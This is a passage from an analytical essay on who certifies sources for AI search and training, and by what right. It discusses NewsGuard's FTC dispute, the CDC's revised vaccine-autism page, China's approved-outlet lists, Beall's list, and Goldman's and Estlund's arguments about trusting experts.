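
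It is easy, in this sense, to answer whether a journal has retracted a paper, because the answer is on record, and every system should have it as soon as possible. Judging whether a new drug is slightly better than an old one is much closer to the problem Zollman had in mind, and relying on a single list of approved trials could do real harm in that case.

### Shared sources can also be right

Systems that share good sources will agree mostly because they are right. If ten medical tools all give the correct dose of a common drug, their answers are highly correlated, but there is no benefit in having one give a different dose. The tools that rely on the fewest outlets may also choose the best-rated ones. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* found that OpenAI's models relied on the fewest outlets, and that 96.2% of their news citations with a quality rating went to highly rated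 sites, compared with 89.7% for Perplexity's. This is only moderately reassuring because the ratings share the raters' weaknesses.

The panels of AI judges show more directly that independence is of little use when the judges are often wrong. On a test of 400 pairs of answers, the three strongest models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent voices, but their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. The ten judges built from smaller models were equivalent to 3.75 independent voices on the same test, but were right only 60.3% of the time, with ties counted as wrong.

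Hossain and colleagues also tried a mixed panel of six strong models and five weaker ones, which was worth 3.8 voices. It scored 91.5% on that test, slightly worse than the three strong models. On a harder test about the safety of answers, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the three strong models 68.0%. Each gap amounts to ten or fewer questions, so luck could explain both. But the gaps fit the view, now broadly shared by Zollman and his critics, that variety is most useful when even the best sources are often wrong.

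## Who certifies sources, and by what right

When many AI systems rely on one list of sources, the people who write that list have a lot of influence over what everyone else reads. Very few of them were elected, and most never have to explain their decisions to the people who read the systems' answers.

| Certifier | Who appoints it | Who pays | Who can appeal | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
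| Wikipedia's editors | Nobody, since people volunteer | Donors fund the site | Any editor | Other editors |
| Rating companies, such as NewsGuard | Owners | Readers, advertisers, AI companies | Rated sites can comment before publication | Owners |
| Journal indexes, such as Scopus | Owners | Mostly universities | Journals, usually by reapplying | Owners |
| Professional bodies | Members | Members, journal subscribers, sponsors | Mostly members | Members |
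| AI developers | Managers | Users and investors | Often nobody, formally | Managers |
| States | Politicians | Taxpayers | Anyone with a case, if the courts are independent | Voters, if elections are free |

Some certifiers have a stake in what they judge. Elsevier owns Scopus and publishes many of the journals in it, although an outside board of academics reviews new titles. AI developers are probably the hardest certifiers to challenge, because an outlet may never learn that a company left it out of a search index, and users can't object to a list they haven't seen.

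### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

NewsGuard, which rates news sites from 0 to 100, has been fighting the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that enforces competition and consumer law. The dispute is about advertising, but AI companies buy the same ratings.

Advertisers buy ratings because they can't inspect every site. According to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), an average automated campaign runs on 44,000 websites. The FTC suspects that advertisers and their agencies illegally agreed to use shared lists of unsuitable sites, which would have cut off those sites' income. In May 2025, the FTC sent NewsGuard a demand for documents going back to 2018, with 31 requests about its methods, ratings, customers and finances.

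NewsGuard gave the FTC more than 41,000 pages. In January 2026 it asked the agency to cancel the demand. NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026) calls the demand unconstitutional retaliation for its journalism. NewsGuard sued in February. Its evidence included a November 2024 post in which Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, accused NewsGuard of having "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media.

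Ferguson himself wrote the ruling on the petition, the *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. He points out that organisations that had published nothing similar also received demands, that NewsGuard hadn't changed what it published, and that it faced no penalty unless a court enforced the demand. These arguments are reasonable, but NewsGuard was asking whether Ferguson had acted out of hostility to its ratings, and he was the wrong person to decide that.

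NewsGuard had more to lose from the FTC's orders to advertising agencies. In September 2025 the FTC approved the merger of two agencies, Omnicom and Interpublic, on terms that effectively barred Omnicom from using NewsGuard, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard blames lobbying by Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster it had rated poorly. In April 2026 Dentsu, WPP and Publicis settled on similar terms. They can't direct advertisers' money according to outlets' "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the advertiser explicitly asks them to. Havas later agreed to an order too, which the FTC says put all six major agencies under such orders. One commissioner approved the Havas order alone because the other had recused himself.

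The FTC withdrew its demand on 16 April 2026, saying the settlements had made the records unnecessary. Judge Dabney Friedrich then denied an injunction against the agency because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeals judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about that harm in early October. As of that hearing, no court had decided whether the FTC had retaliated.

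Other organisations have done better against the agency. A judge blocked a similar demand to Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, and in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) the D.C. Circuit refused to lift the block while the FTC appealed. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups* (2026) describes two more injunctions, for medical bodies that support gender-affirming care. In both cases the judge thought the retaliation claim would probably succeed.

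The FTC has a point about shared lists, which carry the danger of monoculture. If all the big agencies avoid the same sites, one unfair rating could cost a small publisher most of its advertising. But the agencies settled, so no court tested the allegations, and the settlement terms go further than preventing collusion requires. An order could simply forbid agencies to agree on a common list. These terms also restrict an agency that independently decides accurate outlets are a better place for its clients' money.

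### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

The NewsGuard dispute is about a state acting against a private certifier. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) presents a different problem, because almost every certifier approved it, and it is one of the five sources allowed in OpenAI's sample medical search.

On 19 November 2025 the CDC replaced its page on autism and vaccines. The old page said that researchers had found no links between vaccine ingredients and autism, according to CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*. The new page states that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim" and that health authorities have ignored studies supporting a link.

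The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told The New York Times that he had personally ordered the change. KFF Health News quotes the head of a group of current and former health officials as saying that nobody consulted the CDC's developmental disability specialists. Debra Houry, the agency's former chief medical officer, made the same complaint in CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. The revised claims were still on the page in September 2026.

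The CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* justifies the change with the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality of the information they publish. Its argument is fair on one point, since most of the research concerns the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, and a 2012 review by the Institute of Medicine found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine. A careful editor could have narrowed the old statement to reflect those limits.

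The new page goes much further. It says that studies "have not ruled out" a link, but no study can rule out every possible effect, and by that standard nobody could call anything safe. It also acknowledges that a large Danish study found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders from aluminium in vaccines, but highlights a higher rate of one diagnosis among children born in certain years. A study that examines many subgroups will usually find a few such results by chance. *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, by a fact-checking project at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that rigorous studies have repeatedly found no link between vaccines and autism.

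The usual advice to prefer newer sources is wrong here for AI systems. A model trained on a snapshot from early 2025 learned the better version of the page, while a tool that searches the CDC's website today finds the worse one. An address filter can't detect the change, because the address is the same. A retraction check won't flag the page either, since it is a web page and doesn't mention Andrew Wakefield's retracted paper. The page still has the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism", now with an asterisk, above text that rejects the statement. Search software that splits pages into passages could therefore find support for either position on the same page.

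There is only indirect evidence of how this has affected AI systems. *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, 2026) tested four models on 90 multiple-choice questions in March 2026, four months after the change. Gemini answered 98% correctly and ChatGPT, which did worst, 86%. These scores are mildly reassuring, but an overall score could hide a wrong answer about autism. The questions also came from a government information website. If a researcher took questions from the CDC's new page in the same way, a model would lose marks for saying that vaccines don't cause autism.

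The US government now has its own chatbot, America.gov. Gounder asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and reported in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that it got some right and some wrong. A better test of the CDC page's influence would be to ask one model the same question with the old page, with the new page and with neither.

Professional bodies quickly offered themselves as alternatives. The day after the change, the American College of Physicians' *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025) called the idea that vaccines cause autism outdated and disproven. A survey of 1,006 adults that same week found that Americans were more likely to accept guidance from the American Medical Association (AMA) than from the CDC (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Americans More Likely to Accept Guidance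 from AMA than CDC*). Brown's *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (2026) found that by the following summer many paediatricians felt unable to send families to the CDC for information, and some were writing their own.

### China's approved sources

In China, the state decides which news outlets other websites may republish. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, keeps the list. The October 2021 version had 1,358 outlets, about four times as many as the 2016 version. The regulator said it had dropped some outlets that performed poorly or lacked influence. Caixin, a business publisher known for its investigations and widely seen as influential, was on the 2016 list but not the 2021 one.

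The rules for training data are separate. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which a Chinese standards committee issued in 2024, requires developers to assess each source before they collect from it. They must not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. Staff must then check at least 4,000 random items from the whole training collection, and 96% must pass. A revised version of the document became a national standard in November 2025.

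This is better quality control than most of what certifiers do elsewhere. Staff examine samples of the text instead of relying on a source's reputation, and the samples are large enough that a collection with 5% unacceptable items would pass only about 0.2% of the time.

The category of harmful content includes rumours and obscenity, but also material that damages the nation's honour or interests. The check could therefore reject an accurate report of an official's corruption and pass a flattering false one. The 2024 document also calls for several sources for each language and type of data, but this offers little protection against monoculture if the same authorities decide what all of those sources may publish.

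### Beall's list

Around 2010, Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado Denver, began publishing a list of what he called predatory publishers, which charge authors to publish and do little or no genuine peer review. By the end of 2016 it named more than 1,100 publishers. No state or company backed him, but researchers around the world consulted the list, and some universities used it when deciding whom to hire or promote.

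Beall's judgements were tested fairly directly, which is unusual for a source rating. For *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013), the journalist John Bohannon sent versions of a fake and obviously flawed cancer paper to 304 open-access journals. Of the publishers that reached a decision, 82% of those on Beall's list accepted it, as did 45% of those in the Directory of Open Access Journals, a whitelist. So Beall was good at spotting bad publishers, although nearly one in five of those he listed rightly rejected the paper, and the whitelist's result was in some ways more alarming.

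Critics objected that one person was deciding the reputations of journals worldwide, and that he distrusted open access in general. He had written an article attacking the open-access movement as a political campaign against commercial publishers. He published his criteria, however, and from 2013 publishers could appeal to a small advisory board. MDPI, a large Swiss-based publisher, appealed successfully and was removed from his list in 2015.

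Beall took the list down in January 2017. In *What I Learned from Predatory Publishers* (2017), he wrote that he had faced intense pressure from his university and feared for his job, and that publishers had kept complaining to university officials. The university said the decision was his. Nobody had shown that the list as a whole was wrong, but it depended on one employee with a few advisers, which made it vulnerable to sustained pressure.

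Other people soon put copies of Beall's list online, and an anonymous editor has added to one of them. A publisher that reformed in 2018 could therefore still be listed, and Beall can no longer remove it. In 2017 the company Cabells launched a commercial list, which is sturdier than Beall's because it has paid staff, but fewer people can see it because it requires a subscription.

The FTC took a different approach to OMICS, one of the publishers on the list, and sued it in 2016 over specific deceptions, such as hiding fees from authors and naming academics as editors without their agreement. OMICS could answer the evidence in court, and in 2019 a judge ordered it to pay about $50 million. The case took almost three years for one publisher, so lawsuits could never replace a list of a thousand. But they are a much better model for a state that wants to act against bad sources than the terms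 the FTC later imposed on advertising agencies.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined the problem behind all four disputes in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Two people claim to be experts and disagree, and a novice has to decide which one to believe without being able to judge the subject directly. He considers five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

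1. the arguments that the two experts give, including how well each answers the other
2. whether other experts agree
3. what people who assess experts think of them, including their qualifications
4. signs of self-interest or bias
5. their track records

Agreement sounds like the simplest of these, but Goldman shows that numbers alone prove little. If one expert has already endorsed a claim, a second expert's endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

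Pr(second endorses | claim true, first endorsed) / Pr(second endorses | claim false, first endorsed)

Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and the first expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. That expert's endorsement raises the odds that the claim is true to 4 to 1. A second expert who is equally good and works independently raises them to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the second expert just repeats the first, the second endorsement adds no evidence and the odds stay at 4 to 1, even if a thousand more experts do the same.

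A second expert's agreement can add evidence even if that expert isn't completely independent of the first. Suppose the second expert usually defers but sometimes checks, and so endorses 90% of the first expert's true claims and 60% of the false ones. The fraction is then 90/60, or 1.5, and the odds rise to 6 to 1. Goldman's test is whether the second expert would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false.

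In the dispute over vaccines and autism, the many medical groups that signed a joint statement mostly read the same studies, so their signatures shouldn't be counted as separate evidence. The studies themselves are much closer to independent. KFF Health News counts more than 25 large ones that found no link, by different teams in several countries. The CDC objects on its page that children abroad receive vaccines on different schedules. That would be a reason for caution if the foreign studies disagreed with the American ones, but since they agree, the variety makes a shared mistake less likely. The CDC's better objection is that the studies it discusses all look back at existing records, and a shared weakness could in principle skew all their results.

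Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence. A novice can't follow an astronomer's calculations but can see whether the predicted eclipse happens. Beall passed a test of roughly this kind. But a track record is evidence about the people and methods behind it, and those can change while the web address stays the same. The CDC's track record is what makes its new page dangerous, because the scientists who earned the agency's reputation had, by several accounts, no part in writing the page.

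Evidence of bias is harder to use, since almost everyone in these disputes has a motive. Newsmax wants better ratings, NewsGuard sells ratings, and Kennedy campaigned against vaccines for years before he took office. NewsGuard says one advocacy group accused it of bias against conservatives and another of bias towards them. The accusations can't both be right, but one could be, so complaints from both sides don't show that NewsGuard is unbiased.

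### Knowing better and being in charge

Even if a novice could identify the real experts, it wouldn't follow that everyone must obey them. David Estlund makes this argument in *Democratic Authority* (2008). His reply to anyone who thinks that knowing better entitles a person to be in charge is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and he calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy.

Estlund accepts that political questions can have better and worse answers, and that some people know more about them than others. But he argues that nobody may force rules on others without a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. An educated elite might also share prejudices that do more harm than its knowledge does good. He thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than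 chance, and partly because this justification doesn't require anyone to accept that a particular group is wiser.

Estlund was writing about laws and force, so his argument doesn't apply to every list. NewsGuard sells advice that nobody has to buy, and it needs no democratic mandate to publish an opinion about a website. The same was true of Beall until universities turned his opinion into a rule about other people's careers. Being right about most publishers was then not enough to justify his role. An academic who had lost a promotion was entitled to ask who had given Beall that role, and the answer was the university, which had not taken much responsibility for it.

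An AI developer's whitelist falls somewhere between advice and compulsion. Users can switch to another product, but that freedom is of little use to someone who doesn't know that a filter exists, or whose hospital chose the product. Telling users which sources a tool may search, and letting them change the list, would bring the whitelist much closer to advice. It wouldn't help with training data, because users can't choose a different training collection when they ask a question.

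Someone has to choose the defaults. A developer who refuses to rate anything still has to put some pages above others, and would probably end up favouring whoever is best at attracting links. Developers can still judge sources under Estlund's argument, but "our experts chose this list" is an incomplete answer to someone who has to live with it.

States are different because they can compel people. The FTC can reasonably claim authority over collusion, since an elected Congress gave it that job. It has no comparable claim to decide which outlets or AI answers are accurate. In July 2026 it took public comments on a draft policy about the accuracy of AI systems. In *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke*, a hostile commentary, Masnick (2026) expects the agency to use the policy to punish companies whose models give answers that the administration dislikes. A narrower policy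 that covered only companies that lie about how often their products make mistakes would be easier to defend. Those companies are deceiving their customers, and proving that in court would resemble the case against OMICS.

The CDC page shows that Estlund's point also holds in reverse. Kennedy holds office under an elected president and may well have had the legal power to order the change. That power would let him decide what the website says, but it has no bearing on whether vaccines cause autism. China's list has the same weakness, and the government behind it wasn't elected. A developer who approves a government source because it is official is mistaking authority for evidence that the source is accurate.

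### Appeals

An appeal lets people outside the certifier point out its mistakes, and an outlet often knows things about itself that a rater doesn't. NewsGuard sends its findings to a site before publishing them and includes relevant replies. It says more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices as a result, though some of them will have improved their disclosure rather than their accuracy.

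Suing is a much weaker option for the outlets. *Consortium News*, a left-leaning site, sued NewsGuard for defamation in 2023 over the low ratings it had received. A federal court dismissed the case in 2025 because the ratings were protected opinion. That seems right, since a certifier that could be sued over every low score would soon avoid giving them. But it means that outlets can usually challenge a rating only through the certifier's own procedure.

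Appeals take time to handle. NewsGuard has rated 38,742 sources. If 1% of them appealed each year and each appeal took ten hours, the work would occupy about two full-time people. That is manageable for a company but not for a librarian with another job. Frequent appeals also wear certifiers down, as Beall found, and favour publishers with the resources to keep complaining.

Appeals also push ratings upward, because outlets have reason to appeal ratings that are unfairly low but not ones that are unfairly high. A fair procedure would therefore let readers challenge high ratings too, and would publish the arguments so that others could check them. Wikipedia's noticeboard does both, though it takes a lot of volunteers' time.

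### Competing certifiers

Having several certifiers limits the damage when one of them fails. When the CDC changed its page, doctors could already turn to the American Academy of Pediatrics and state health departments. In a country with one official source, they might have had no alternative. A developer could also treat disagreement between certifiers as a warning. If the CDC and the main medical societies contradict each other, the model's answer should describe the disagreement and explain the evidence, even if the developer trusts both.

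Competition among certifiers causes confusion. By early March 2026, 29 states and Washington, D.C., had announced that they would no longer fully follow the CDC's childhood vaccine schedule, according to KFF, so official advice now depends on where a family lives. Competition also lets people choose a certifier that agrees with them. An AI company could likewise choose whichever ratings offend the fewest customers or politicians.

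Competition among certifiers helps only if they assess sources independently. Goldman's fraction applies to them as much as to experts, and many existing ratings draw on one another.

### Ratings that expire

When a rating expires, someone has to review the source again. Certifiers had approved the CDC on the basis of decades of good work, and most lists had no way to detect that its leadership had changed. If sources change at random times, a changed source keeps its old rating for six months on average when certifiers renew ratings every year, and for two years when they renew them every four years.

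Shorter terms mean more work. Renewing 38,742 ratings every year would require about 155 reviews each working day. A certifier with that workload will probably renew most of them without much thought, and a rushed renewal is in one way worse than an old rating, because its recent date makes it look current. Certifiers could save effort by reviewing a source after events such as a change of owner, a change of editor or a purge of its staff. For the few dozen official pages that medical tools rely on most, software could alert someone whenever the text changes, which would have caught the CDC's revision within a day.

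Certifiers also have to decide what happens when a rating expires. If the source becomes unapproved, small outlets will suffer most, because reviewing local newspapers is rarely a priority. If the old rating stays in force but is labeled out of date, as on Wikipedia, the label may not reach the software that uses the list.

Expiry also has a political drawback, because each renewal gives someone a chance to pressure the certifier, or gives the certifier a chance to pressure the source. An editor in China who knows that officials will revise the list of approved outlets, and who saw what happened to Caixin, has good reason to be careful about what to publish in the meantime.
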